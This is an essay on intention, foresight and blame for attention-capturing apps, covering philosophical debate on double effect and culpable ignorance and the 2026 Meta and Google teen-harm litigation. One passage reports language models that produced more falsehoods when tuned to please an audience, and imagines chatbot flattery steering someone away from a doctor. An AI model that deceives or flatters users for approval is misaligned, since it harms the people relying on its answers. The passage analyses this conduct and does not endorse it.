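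Quinn restricts the idea to acts that would violate someone's rights whatever the intention behind them. A court that summons a juror uses the juror for its own ends and restricts their liberty, but does not violate their rights. A learner who understands what the language app does, and chose it for that reason, likewise has no obvious complaint, but a player whom the puzzle app's makers misled may have one. With this restriction, the difference between the apps depends less on what the makers want and more on what users have knowingly agreed to.

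Critics have found cases that Quinn's version gets wrong in both directions. In one from Fischer and colleagues, Jack wants to ask Mary out in the library, but Sam is sitting there. Jack gets him to leave by lying about music at a coffeehouse, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way there. Jack has used Sam for his own purpose and violated Sam's right not to be deceived, and Sam has died as a result. Quinn's version therefore puts Jack in the same class as the terror bomber, although he only told a small lie.

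McMahan describes a nephew who sends his wealthy uncle out in a storm to close the car windows, hoping that lightning will kill him. The chance is one in a million, but the uncle is struck and dies. Asking someone to close a window violates no right, so Quinn's version of the doctrine of double effect cannot explain why the nephew acts wrongly. Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, adds that people can do some apparently permissible things for the same reasons that Quinn finds objectionable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear solution to the problem of closeness has emerged.

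### Whether intention matters at all

The problem would disappear if there were no moral line between what people aim at and what they knowingly cause. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, preferred to say that a person intends every consequence they foresee as certain or probable. He argued that people cannot escape responsibility for a foreseen bad result by pleading that they did not want it, because they chose it along with the results they did want. On this definition, the makers of both apps intend the compulsion, though the language app's makers may have a better justification.

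A defender of double effect can accept much of this and agree that people are responsible for the side effects they foresee. The defender claims only that causing harm as a side effect can be easier to justify than causing it intentionally.

Sidgwick treats motives separately from intentions. A man who commits perjury to save his father has a good motive and a wrong intention. A prosecutor may be unable to stop hating a man he rightly prosecutes, but he can refuse to do anything he would do only out of hatred, such as adding needless insults. The same test works for commercial motives. Nobody can expect a company that sells a health app to stop wanting money, but the company can leave out features that nobody would add for the sake of health.

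Judith Jarvis Thomson attacked the doctrine more directly. *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan, 2009) quotes her example of a pilot who asks whether he may drop bombs that will destroy a military target and also kill children. Thomson thought the answer should depend on the target, the children and the other facts of the situation. She thought it would be very strange to tell the pilot that it depends on his intentions, as if he had to look inside himself for the answer.

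T. M. Scanlon, in the opening essay of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, takes a similar view and tries to explain why the doctrine seems so plausible by distinguishing two uses of moral principles: deciding what to do and assessing how somebody decided. If a woman breaks a promise for money, we may criticise her for putting money first, but the act was wrong because she had promised. Likewise, Scanlon argues, terror bombing is wrong because frightening the public is not the kind of military objective that can justify killing. A bad intention shows something about the pilot but does not make an otherwise permissible raid impermissible.

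On this view, a team deciding whether to release the language app should ask who will suffer, how badly and for what benefit, rather than whether they mean well. In Scanlon's treatment of bombing, a raid on a factory that will also demoralise the public is permissible only if it would be permissible without counting the demoralisation as a benefit. This suggests that if compulsive learners bring in extra money, the team should leave that money out when weighing the app's benefits against its harm.

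Scanlon does allow that intentions can matter indirectly. Suppose a man tells his troubles to a friend who secretly plans to put them in a comic novel. The friend does wrong by letting him go on talking under a false impression. Similarly, a learner may spend an hour on an app every evening, believing that its makers designed that hour to teach. If they designed it to show advertisements, they wrong the learner by letting the misunderstanding continue, even if the learner comes to no other harm.

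### How defenders reply

McMahan thinks these attacks have probably made double effect a minority view among moral philosophers, but he argues that they fail. He replies to Thomson that the doctrine does not ask people to inspect their intentions. Someone who wants to act permissibly usually settles on an intention only after deciding what is permissible. And if someone already has the terror bomber's reason for dropping the bombs, we can tell them not to act on it.

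McMahan also responds to critics who say that the victims of a raid have no complaint about the pilot's bad intention, because it makes them no worse off. He argues that this objection would undermine a belief many of these critics hold, that killing is worse than letting die. If an enemy is about to murder a man whom a passer-by could save only by making a great sacrifice, the passer-by may let him die. But the passer-by may not shoot him first to preserve his organs for transplants, although this would leave the man no worse off. If the difference between killing and letting die can matter here, perhaps the pilot's intention can matter too.

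FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, says that Thomson and others have misunderstood the doctrine of double effect. FitzPatrick argues that defenders can state it without making permissibility depend on an individual's character if they distinguish types of act from particular instances of them. Moschella objects that Scanlon has not explained why only military targets can justify killing in war. Moschella's own explanation, which comes from natural law theory, is that it is always wrong to choose to destroy a basic good such as life. Moschella concedes that the doctrine depends on that theory. Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, considers Scanlon's approach a workable alternative because it separates the questions of what an act means, whether it is permissible and who is to blame.

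The aims behind persuasive systems matter for a more practical reason. Thomson's examples hold the effects fixed, but a team that tunes a product every week keeps changing its effects. Thomas Nagel, whom Moschella quotes, argued that to aim at an evil is to let it guide what one does. A terror bomber will change course if the civilians move, while a conscientious tactical bomber will choose an hour when few of them are nearby. If an A/B test shows that a new version halves compulsive use and teaches just as well, the language app's makers have every reason to adopt it. The puzzle app's makers would reject a similar improvement. Although both apps began with 10,000 compulsive users, their numbers would soon differ. Even if Scanlon is right that an intention does not make an act wrong, the makers' intention is good evidence of what their product will do next.

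Investigators need to be careful with that evidence, because people's judgements of intention are biased. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. If a man diverts a runaway trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower, many people may say he meant to kill the workman, but if he does it to save five people, they may call the death a side effect. A critic who dislikes a company could make the same mistake, so it is safer to rely on the company's targets, its internal messages and the product versions it chose to keep.

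### Harms that nobody foresaw

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gives the example of a workman who throws slates off a roof without checking the street and injures a passer-by. It never occurred to the workman that anyone might be there, but most people blame him anyway, because he should have looked and could easily have done so. Foreseeable side effects are also harms caused by negligence. Courts ask a similar question, whether reasonable care was taken, as one court did about Instagram and YouTube.

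It is less obvious whether such blame is fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* starts from the intuitive idea that people are to blame for an action only if they were aware of certain things. Gideon Rosen used this idea to argue that we can seldom be confident in blaming anyone.

Suppose the language app's makers never realised it could cause compulsive use. On Rosen's view, this excuses them unless they are to blame for their ignorance. They are to blame for it only if they earlier failed to do something they should have done, such as running a study. If they did not realise they should run one, we have to ask whether they are to blame for that ignorance too, and so on backwards. The chain can end in blame only if, at some point, somebody knew what they ought to do and did not do it, which philosophers call akrasia, and we can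 rarely be sure that this happened.

FitzPatrick, in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, replies that ignorance can be culpable even if nobody ever knowingly did wrong. People may have had the ability and opportunity to learn better, but failed to because of vices they exercised voluntarily. For example, a founder who dismisses every complaint as coming from people who don't understand the product may sincerely believe it is harmless, but could have listened. George Sher goes further and defends "responsibility without awareness". He argues that people can be to blame for a lapse they never chose if it falls below a reasonable standard and results from their own character and habits of mind.

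These replies seem right about companies, which choose what to measure. If a company records every click and never asks its users how they sleep, its ignorance reflects its priorities, even if no one there ever thought of asking. Rosen's argument has more force for individuals. A junior programmer with no access to the data and no authority to order a study may never have had a real chance to learn of the harm.

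Makers can foresee a harm without having proof of it, which weakens their common excuse that they had no proof. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, philosophers tend to analyse foresight as true belief, which requires less than knowledge. A team that correctly believes its app is keeping children awake has foreseen the harm, even if its evidence would not satisfy a scientific journal.

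What the makers were ignorant of also matters. Some did not know that users were losing sleep, while others knew but saw nothing wrong with it. Some philosophers hold that a blameless mistake about the facts excuses people, but a mistake about right and wrong does not. Rosen thinks both can excuse.

### Luck, and finding out

Suppose two companies release the same untested feature with the same lack of care. Many of the first company's users develop insomnia, while the second company's users, who happen to be older, are unaffected. Most people would blame the first company far more, although both ran the same risk. This puzzle is known as moral luck, and Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made it famous in the 1970s.

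Sidgwick's principle implies that the two companies acted equally wrongly, because what we judge wrong, strictly speaking, is the choice of effects as the person foresaw them and not the effects that happened to follow. The point was still in dispute when Broad (1914) asked whether the actual or the probable consequences of an act are ethically relevant. If probable consequences are what count, we can assess a decision by its expected harm. This is the size of each possible harm, h, multiplied by its probability, p, and added together:

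E = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …

Suppose the language app's makers are unsure what effect their counter will have. Before release, they have good reason to think there is a 10 per cent chance that it will make 10,000 people compulsive users, and a 90 per cent chance that it will affect nobody. The expected number is 0.1 × 10,000, or 1,000 people. They should weigh that figure against the benefits, and it remains the right figure for judging their decision even if nobody comes to harm.

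What actually happens still matters, because it determines whom the company has hurt and may need to compensate. It can also tell the makers something they did not know at the start. Say they run a trial that has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the harm if it is real, and a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm if it is not. If the trial comes out positive, the probability that the harm is real rises to about 47 per cent:

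P = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.47

The expected number of people affected is now about 4,700. A decision that was reasonable in January can be reckless in March, even though the app has not changed.

Unlike a workman who has thrown a slate, a company can still alter its app or switch it off. After the trial it foresees the danger, so each day it leaves the app unchanged is a new decision made with that knowledge. If it thinks the harm probable, it now intends the harm in Sidgwick's sense. If its staff believe they ought to act and do nothing, they are also knowingly at fault in the way Rosen requires. Under double effect, the company must show again that it has a serious enough reason to continue and has done what it can to reduce the harm.

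Carrying on does not by itself turn a side effect into an aim, but the company's next decisions may. Suppose the team finds a simple change that would end most of the compulsive use, and rejects it because compulsive learners are the most likely to renew their subscriptions. The company then relies on the compulsion for income, as the puzzle app's makers do.

### Dividing responsibility

Users also make choices. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander agree with the ethicist Kenneth Andersen that, in simple cases, persuader and persuaded are both fully accountable for the outcome. On this view, if Brian convinces Fannie to murder Jeff, both are fully responsible, and neither's responsibility reduces the other's.

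That is plausible for Brian and Fannie, who both know what they are doing to someone else. It is less plausible for a compulsive player, who is the victim and whose judgement the makers may have deliberately bypassed. The better a system is at bypassing people's reasoning, the less sense it makes to hold them fully accountable for what they do under its influence.

It is also hard to tell who inside a company is responsible. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander hold a programmer hired to write persuasive software more accountable than an artist hired to paint a billboard, because the programmer creates something that actively persuades. But many people work on a modern product, and each may know only a little. Suppose an analyst notices that some learners are active at three in the morning, a designer who has not seen the analyst's chart adds the counter, and an executive who knows about neither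 sets a target for daily use. Together they have enough information to predict the harm, but none of them predicts it.

Executives have a duty to make sure that warnings reach someone who can act on them, and are at fault if they neglect it. If blame always required one person who knew about the harm, companies could avoid blame by dividing up the work. The analyst has a smaller duty, mainly to report what the chart shows.

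Double effect is hard to apply here because people who work on the same feature may have different aims. The designer may want the counter to help people learn, while the executive wants it because obsessed learners come back. It is unclear whose intention decides whether the company may release it. Thomson and Scanlon avoid this difficulty because they would look at the feature's effects and at what could justify them.

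Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, points out that when people rely on generative AI for advice or planning, it can become unclear how to attribute responsibility among its developers, the organisations that deploy it and its users. Because the output can seem to come from someone with intentions, users may defer to it and become less vigilant. A developer who builds a chatbot to seem like a wise friend has weak grounds for blaming users who trust it.

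### Influence that no human intended

In the late 1990s, Fogg and others denied that computers have intentions. Designers had written the rules for most of the devices they discussed, but nobody writes a language model's individual replies. No person intended the extra falsehoods in El and Zou's experiments, which leaves the question of whether the models could have intended them.

Whether an AI system can intend a harm depends on what an intention is. If an intention requires understanding or experience like a person's, then, as Klenk says, the ability to plan and use tools is not enough to show that a system has one. In a looser, functional sense, a system has an aim if it reliably adjusts its behaviour to bring about a certain result. An AI agent that tries another route to a goal when the first one fails has an aim in this sense, whether or not it has any experiences.

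El and Zou's models may have had the functional aim of pleasing their audience, with falsehood as a means. But training could also have made their style more dramatic, with more errors as a by-product. Giving the audience a reliable fact-checker could help distinguish these possibilities. If a model then stopped inventing figures but kept its dramatic style, that would suggest the falsehoods had been a means. The makers of the two apps can be distinguished in a similar way, by asking what they would change if the harm no longer served their purpose.

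Attributing aims to a model would not reduce the responsibility of the people who trained and released it, just as Fannie's guilt does not reduce Brian's. Those people also would not be excused because no human intended the harm, if they could have predicted it with reasonable care.

Intention matters more for whether such influence counts as manipulation. Some definitions require an intention to bypass the other person's reasoning, so if a chatbot's flattery leads someone not to see a doctor, and neither the chatbot nor any person intended this, it isn't manipulation. Klenk asks how we should evaluate such influence, and notes that even influence with a good aim, such as healthier behaviour, is ethically problematic if it bypasses reasoning or consent. It is therefore more useful to ask how the influence works and what it does to people, which investigators can study without first deciding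 whether a machine has intentions. The European Union's AI Act partly follows this approach, since its ban on certain manipulative systems covers their effects as well as their objectives.

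## Instagram, YouTube and harm to teenagers

In 2026 a jury verdict, a court ruling and a settlement in America addressed harm to teenagers from apps built to hold their attention. None of them required a finding that the companies behind the apps meant to cause that harm. On 25 March a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent towards a young woman who had used both apps compulsively as a child. In August a New Mexico judge ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, and later that month Meta agreed to pay most of the American states up to $17.1 billion.

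### What the features were for

The lawsuits are about everyday features of the apps. Infinite scroll loads more posts as the user nears the end, so the page never ends. Autoplay starts the next video without the user choosing it. Notifications prompt people to return to the app when they are doing something else, and visible "likes" show them how many people approved of what they posted. Beauty filters smooth the skin or reshape the face in a photo before the user shares it.

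Meta's documents leave little doubt about the purpose of several of these features. Bryan Biedscheid, the New Mexico judge, quotes an internal presentation from May 2020 in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). According to the presentation, notifications, comments and likes encourage teenagers to "keep coming back to the app". It also used arrows to show that fewer notifications lead to fewer sessions, and fewer sessions to less time spent. Infinite scroll and autoplay remove the moments when someone might stop. The purpose of the filters is less well documented, but people presumably post more pictures when they like how they look in them.

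The intended outcome was therefore more use. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in August to a financial motive, saying that the company makes no money from people who step away from the product, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026).

The alleged harms include compulsive use, lost sleep, depression and a distorted body image, and some are more closely tied than others to the company's aim of increasing use. Compulsive users are heavy users, so a team that tunes an app for time spent will tend to favour whatever produces them, whether or not anyone intends this. Depression brings the company nothing and may drive users away. A critic can argue that Meta, like the makers of the puzzle app, intended compulsion as a means to more use, but could hardly argue that it intended anyone's depression.

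### The Los Angeles trial

The plaintiff, known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, and was 20 at the time of the verdict. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports her testimony that she withdrew from friends and family, and that at school she would run to the bathroom to check how many likes her posts had. She said that she developed depression and body dysmorphia, a preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance, as she compared herself with other people and used filters to improve her pictures.

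Her lawyers showed the jury internal documents about attracting children. According to one, to "win big with teens", Meta had to "bring them in as tweens". According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that safety had always been a priority, and asked why people would keep using a product if they were not having a good experience. This is a fair question about most users, but compulsive users keep using a product even though it is making their lives worse.

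The companies argued that Kaley's troubles had other causes. Her medical records described emotional and physical abuse at home, and her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. The companies also said there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness. Snap, which owns Snapchat, and TikTok were also defendants but settled before the trial.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects companies from most claims over what their users post. Kaley's lawyers avoided it by suing over the apps' design rather than users' posts. They also did not need to show that the apps were the only or main cause of the harm. A negligent company is liable if its conduct was a substantial factor, according to a lawyer's analysis from Thomson Reuters (2026).

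The jury answered yes to all seven questions about Instagram on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), and to the same seven about YouTube on a matching form. It found that each company was negligent in designing or operating its platform, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. Each company knew, or should reasonably have known, that its platform was likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way, and that users would not realise this. Each failed to give an adequate warning, which a reasonable company would have given, and that failure was also a substantial factor in the harm.

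The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70 per cent, or $4.2 million, and Google's was $1.8 million. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*), and YouTube followed within days.

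### Negligence, disregard and intent

Michigan Public's headline reports the verdict correctly, but its article says the jury concluded that the apps "were deliberately built to be addictive". The Next Web's *Jury finds Meta and YouTube built ‘addiction machines’ that harmed a child* also says the jury found the companies liable for "intentionally building" addictive platforms. Kaley's lawyers argued this, but neither liability form contains a question about it. A jury could answer yes to all seven questions about a company whose designers had never thought about addiction but should have. The phrase "know or should it reasonably have known" covers both foreseen and foreseeable side effects, so a yes does not show which the jury found.

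The jury went beyond negligence when it considered punitive damages. On a separate *Verdict Form* about damages, it found by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than civil cases usually require, that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". In Californian law, malice covers both an intention to injure and despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, and the form does not show which the jurors had in mind. Kuhl's ruling suggests the second. She upheld the punitive award because the evidence showed a "willful and conscious disregard" for the rights and safety of young users, according to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from a law firm on Kaley's side. MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026)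 confirms that she found ample evidence for the award.

Conscious disregard is a grave fault, but it means expecting a harm and carrying on, without aiming to cause it. Together, the verdict and the ruling support at most the conclusion that the companies aimed to increase use, had reason to expect that this would harm some children, and did too little about it.

The verdict depended on what the companies should have known and done, not on whether they planned to addict children. Good intentions are therefore no defence for other companies, and later plaintiffs do not have to find a memo in which an executive asks for a product that addicts children.

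Whether a company wants compulsive users also affects the choice of remedy. If it does, it will look for a substitute whenever a court removes a feature that produces them, so a judge would have to supervise it closely. If the compulsion is a side effect the company would gladly eliminate, a warning or a limit may be enough. Real companies may be somewhere in between, willing to end the harm but not to lose the hours of use that come with it.

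### What Meta's research shows that it knew

Few companies have left as full a record of what they expected as Meta. Witnesses in New Mexico described an internal report from 2018 in which Meta's staff called autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications "addictive-like". According to the presentation from May 2020, the part of the brain responsible for judgement and foresight is still developing in teenagers, which leaves them very vulnerable to novelty and reward. In August 2022 Meta's researchers reported that 18.3 per cent of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviours associated with problematic use, and that 7.4 per cent were using it late enough at night that it was likely to displace sleep.

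These figures do not measure harm that Instagram caused. A teenager scrolling at two in the morning might have been awake anyway, and "behaviours associated with problematic use" are not a diagnosis. But even without proof of harm, Meta could not plausibly call compulsive use unforeseeable after 2018, and some of its staff had evidently foreseen it.

The dates of such documents matter as well as their contents. Kaley was 11 in about 2017, so a report from 2018 cannot show what Meta knew when she joined Instagram, but it is relevant to what Meta knew in every later year that it kept the features.

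The New Mexico evidence also covers a harm that no product team can have wanted. Instagram recommends accounts similar to those a user already follows, and in June 2019 Meta's testers found that it did the same for people who followed children. According to the internal document on these tests, 26 per cent of the accounts recommended to "groomers", adults who befriend children in order to abuse them, belonged to teenagers. Béjar told the court that the product is very good at connecting people with their interests, including when the interest is little girls. The system was working as designed, but for users its makers had not had in mind. The harm became a foreseen side effect once the testers had reported it.

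Relying on internal research as evidence favors companies that never study their teenage users, because they leave no damaging presentations for a jury to read. The words "should reasonably have known" reduce this advantage because they also cover careless ignorance, but a plaintiff must then show what the missing study would have found.

### The polluting factory

In the first of two stages in New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury decided on 24 March that the company had misled the public about the safety of its platforms, in breach of the state's Unfair Practices Act. To count the violations, the jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 had used the platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks. They settled on 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

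Biedscheid then heard the claim of public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the right to clean air. Meta compared itself to a polluting factory and argued that a court may order a factory to stop its emissions and repair the damage, but may not close it. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against Meta, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as its pollution. In this comparison, the pollution spreads to people who may never open the apps, such as teachers, hospital staff and the police.

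Nuisance law can make a company deal with a side effect it foresaw but did not intend, such as pollution from a factory. New Mexico's nuisance statute requires that the defendant acted knowingly, and the older common law does not require even that. On 6 August Biedscheid held Meta liable under both and ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund, most of it for treatment. He cut the state's proposed programme from fifteen years to five, and also reduced the sum because other companies share the blame.

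The comparison works less well when it comes to the remedy. Many factories can fit a filter to the chimney and go on making the same goods, but Instagram sells advertisers the same hours of use that keep teenagers awake. Biedscheid faced this difficulty with autoplay, infinite scroll and the algorithms that choose posts. He agreed that these features contribute to compulsive use, but he did not restrict any of them. They determine how users see other people's posts, so an order to change them might have violated Section 230 or the constitutional protection of free speech. It could also have ruined Meta's position against rivals that kept the same features. He did restrict notifications and like counts, which have less to do with content. His choice of features therefore depended more on the law and the market than on which ones do the most harm.

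For the features he could not change, he required Meta to give users information. Meta must show teenagers in New Mexico a banner with links to safety material at least once a week, and show new teenage users a screen of advice every day for their first 30 days. This addresses the failure to warn, but warnings help least those people who already know they should stop and cannot. The order sets no deadline for the changes, and Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS NewsHour.

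### The settlement with the states

Twenty-nine states sued Meta together in 2023, and the trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta did not admit wrongdoing, and the agreement needed approval from the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers.

Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years under the agreement, and another $5 billion if its rivals accept similar terms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). YouTube and TikTok would have to adopt a one-hour daily limit, a nighttime block and age checks, and pay the states a matching sum. Reports differ on whether each company would owe all of that sum or half. The $18 billion figure in some accounts includes a separate settlement with Texas.

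The design changes apply to users under 18. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists them, and most correspond clearly to an alleged harm.

| Change in the settlement | Side effect it addresses | New Mexico order |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts the limit | Compulsive use | 90 hours a month |
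| No access from midnight to 6 am, unless a parent lifts the block | Lost sleep | No equivalent |
| No notifications from 10 pm to 7 am or in school hours, by default | Interrupted sleep and lessons | Nearly the same hours |
| Like counts hidden | Craving for approval, comparison with others | Hidden unless a parent agrees |
| No filters that imitate cosmetic procedures | Distorted body image | No equivalent |
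| Option of a feed that is not personalised | Endless scrolling | No change to the feed |
| Stronger age checks | Use by children under 13 | Similar measures |

California describes the rule on likes as a ban, but according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, Meta will hide them "by default", which would allow exceptions. The changes California announced do not cover infinite scroll or autoplay. The time limits make these features matter less, since a teenager can scroll an endless feed for only two hours.

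Unlike dropping a cosmetic filter, which loses Meta little, limiting time on its apps reduces the use it was aiming for. This explains why it wanted its rivals to accept the same terms. States Newsroom's *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) reports that C.J. Mahoney, Meta's chief legal officer, argued that limits on one company would not work because teenagers move between dozens of apps. The remedies may also have side effects. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights organisation, warned that all users will have to undergo invasive age checks and that the restrictions ignore the needs of individual children.

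The settlement does not cover claims by individuals or schools, thousands of which are still pending. Many are in a group of federal cases that courts have been collecting since 2022, according to Bansal (2026) in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*. Kaley's case was a test for about 2,000 others. Jury selection for a second test trial in Los Angeles, against Meta and Snap, began on 28 October. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports that Meta settled within two days, leaving Snap as the only defendant.

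### Whether the apps cause the harm

The surveys that New Mexico relied on show a clear association between frequent social media use and poor mental health. Among the state's high school students in 2023, those who used social media more than once an hour were 36 per cent more likely than the rest to have symptoms of depression, and 25 per cent more likely to have attempted suicide. But unhappy teenagers may also turn to their phones more, and trouble at home can lead to both unhappiness and heavier phone use.

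Zachary Ward, an expert witness for the state, tried to allow for this by adjusting the survey data for other influences that the survey had recorded. He concluded that 21 per cent of the 11- to 17-year-olds with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media. A figure of this kind is an attributable fraction. In its simplest form, if a share p of people are exposed to something that multiplies their risk by r, the fraction of all cases due to the exposure is

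A = p(r − 1) / (1 + p(r − 1))

If half of all teenagers were heavy users and heavy use made a problem 1.5 times as likely, A would be 0.25 / 1.25, or 20 per cent. The formula gives the share of cases caused by social media only if r measures the effect of heavy use itself. If some of the extra risk comes from a family problem that the survey did not ask about, A will be too high.

Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who leaves. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, published in 2025 by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, describes the largest. They paid volunteers, 19,857 on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram, to deactivate their accounts before the 2020 American election, some for six weeks and a control group for one. The researchers combined answers about happiness, depression and anxiety into a single index and measured changes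 in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. Those who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 of a standard deviation more than the control group, and those who left Instagram by 0.041. An improvement of 0.060 would move a person from the middle of the population to just above the 52nd percentile.

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Allcott and three other economists, describes an earlier experiment with similar results. Among people who left Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections, self-reported well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations.

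Both experiments are good evidence that leaving makes adults slightly happier on average, but they are less informative about teenagers because nobody under 18 took part. The participants had agreed to leave for money, so people who would have found it hardest may have refused. Participants also knew that they had left, which may have influenced their answers. Quitting alone may also have different effects from quitting together. A girl who leaves Instagram while her classmates stay may feel left out, although she might be happier if none of them used it.

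Reviews of research on adolescents have reached cautious conclusions. In 2023 a committee of the American National Academies concluded that existing studies did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Meta introduced the report as evidence in New Mexico. In 2024 the psychologist Luisa Fassi and colleagues reviewed 143 studies covering about a million adolescents. Among those with clinical conditions, the correlation between time on social media and symptoms such as anxiety and depression was 0.08, and it was similar in the general population. A correlation of 0.08 accounts for less than 1 per cent of the differences in symptoms between people, and does not show whether social media use affects symptoms or symptoms affect use.

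Ward's estimate is hard to reconcile with the experiments. It implies that about 48 per cent of New Mexico's 11- to 17-year-olds have at least one concern, and that about 38 per cent would without social media. A rough calculation, which treats mental health as a single bell-shaped scale and spreads the harm evenly, suggests that this drop would require an average improvement of about a quarter of a standard deviation, four to six times what Allcott and colleagues found. Teenagers may be more sensitive than adults, and years of use may do more damage than six weeks away can undo. Something other than social media may also account for part of Ward's 21 per cent.

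Meta's experts told Biedscheid that the studies do not definitively establish causation. He called their analysis too restrictive and preferred witnesses who weighed the experiments together with surveys, trends over time and doctors' experience. A court has to decide without waiting for a definitive study. But several kinds of evidence make a strong case only if they have different weaknesses, and an unmeasured cause of unhappiness could distort both the surveys and the doctors' impressions.

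### Small averages and severe harm

A small average effect can include serious harm to some users. If a share s of users are worse off by h standard deviations and nobody else is affected, the average effect is s × h. For example, if Instagram lowered the well-being of 4 per cent of its users by a full standard deviation, a serious loss, and did not affect the rest, the average effect would be 0.04 standard deviations, almost exactly what Allcott and colleagues measured. Meta counted 195,453 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024, and 4 per cent of them would be about 7,800 teenagers.

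The same average could come from a tiny loss for everyone, or from large losses for some people and gains for others. Biedscheid accepted that social media helps people keep in touch with friends, and that isolated members of minorities find support there. Researchers have to look at particular groups to find out how the effects differ between people. Allcott and colleagues did so, and found that the Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25. That analysis was exploratory, so the pattern could be due to chance, but women under 25 are the group in the experiment that most resembles Kaley.

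Meta usually responds that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". This is reasonable as a claim about averages, since everyone involved agrees that family, poverty and much else matter. It is a weaker defence in a case about one person, where the jury only had to decide whether Instagram was a substantial factor. It also doesn't answer the failure to warn, because a company can be obliged to warn users about a danger that affects few of them.

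American courts also apply a rule that a defendant is liable for the full harm it causes a victim, even if someone healthier would have been harmed less. Biedscheid cited this rule when Meta pointed to the other hardships of New Mexico's teenagers. Nearly 200,000 teenagers in the state were on Instagram, so Meta could be sure that some were already depressed or abused, even if it did not know which.

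No experiment has yet changed one feature at a time for teenagers and followed their sleep and mood for months. Having them leave Instagram altogether can't show which features do the damage, because it removes messages from friends along with autoplay. Meta could run a feature-by-feature test more easily than anyone else, since it already uses A/B tests on its products.

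## Ranking posts by predicted engagement

The New Mexico judge did not restrict Meta's ranking algorithms, although they largely determine which posts people see. Most such algorithms fill the top of the feed with the posts a user is most likely to react to. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to encourage conversation between friends. Within a year its own researchers had evidence that the change also rewarded posts that made people angry.

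### How a feed scores a post

When someone opens Facebook, the system gathers the posts they could see from friends, groups and pages they follow, and uses thousands of signals to predict what will interest them, according to Meta. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* reconstructs the next step from the company's public descriptions and from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability p that the user will react in a particular way, such as by liking or commenting. The system multiplies each probability by a weight w, which staff set by hand, and adds up the results. It then multiplies the total by a figure a for how close the user is to the person who posted:

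S = a × (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …)

Posts appear roughly in order of S, with some adjustments for variety.

Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a comment 30, and two equally close friends of a user have each posted something. One post is a calm note about a new library, which the user has a 10 per cent chance of liking and a 0.5 per cent chance of commenting on. The other is an angry post about the mayor, which the user has a 4 per cent chance of liking and a 2 per cent chance of commenting on.

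Calm post: (0.10 × 1) + (0.005 × 30) = 0.25

Angry post: (0.04 × 1) + (0.02 × 30) = 0.64

The angry post ranks first, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. Real probabilities are usually lower, since on most platforms people engage with fewer than 1 per cent of the posts recommended to them. The order depends only on the relative sizes of the probabilities and on the weights. If a comment were worth 3 points, the calm post would score 0.115 and the angry one 0.10. The two posts tie when a comment is worth 4 points, and any higher weight puts the angry post first.

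### What Facebook wanted

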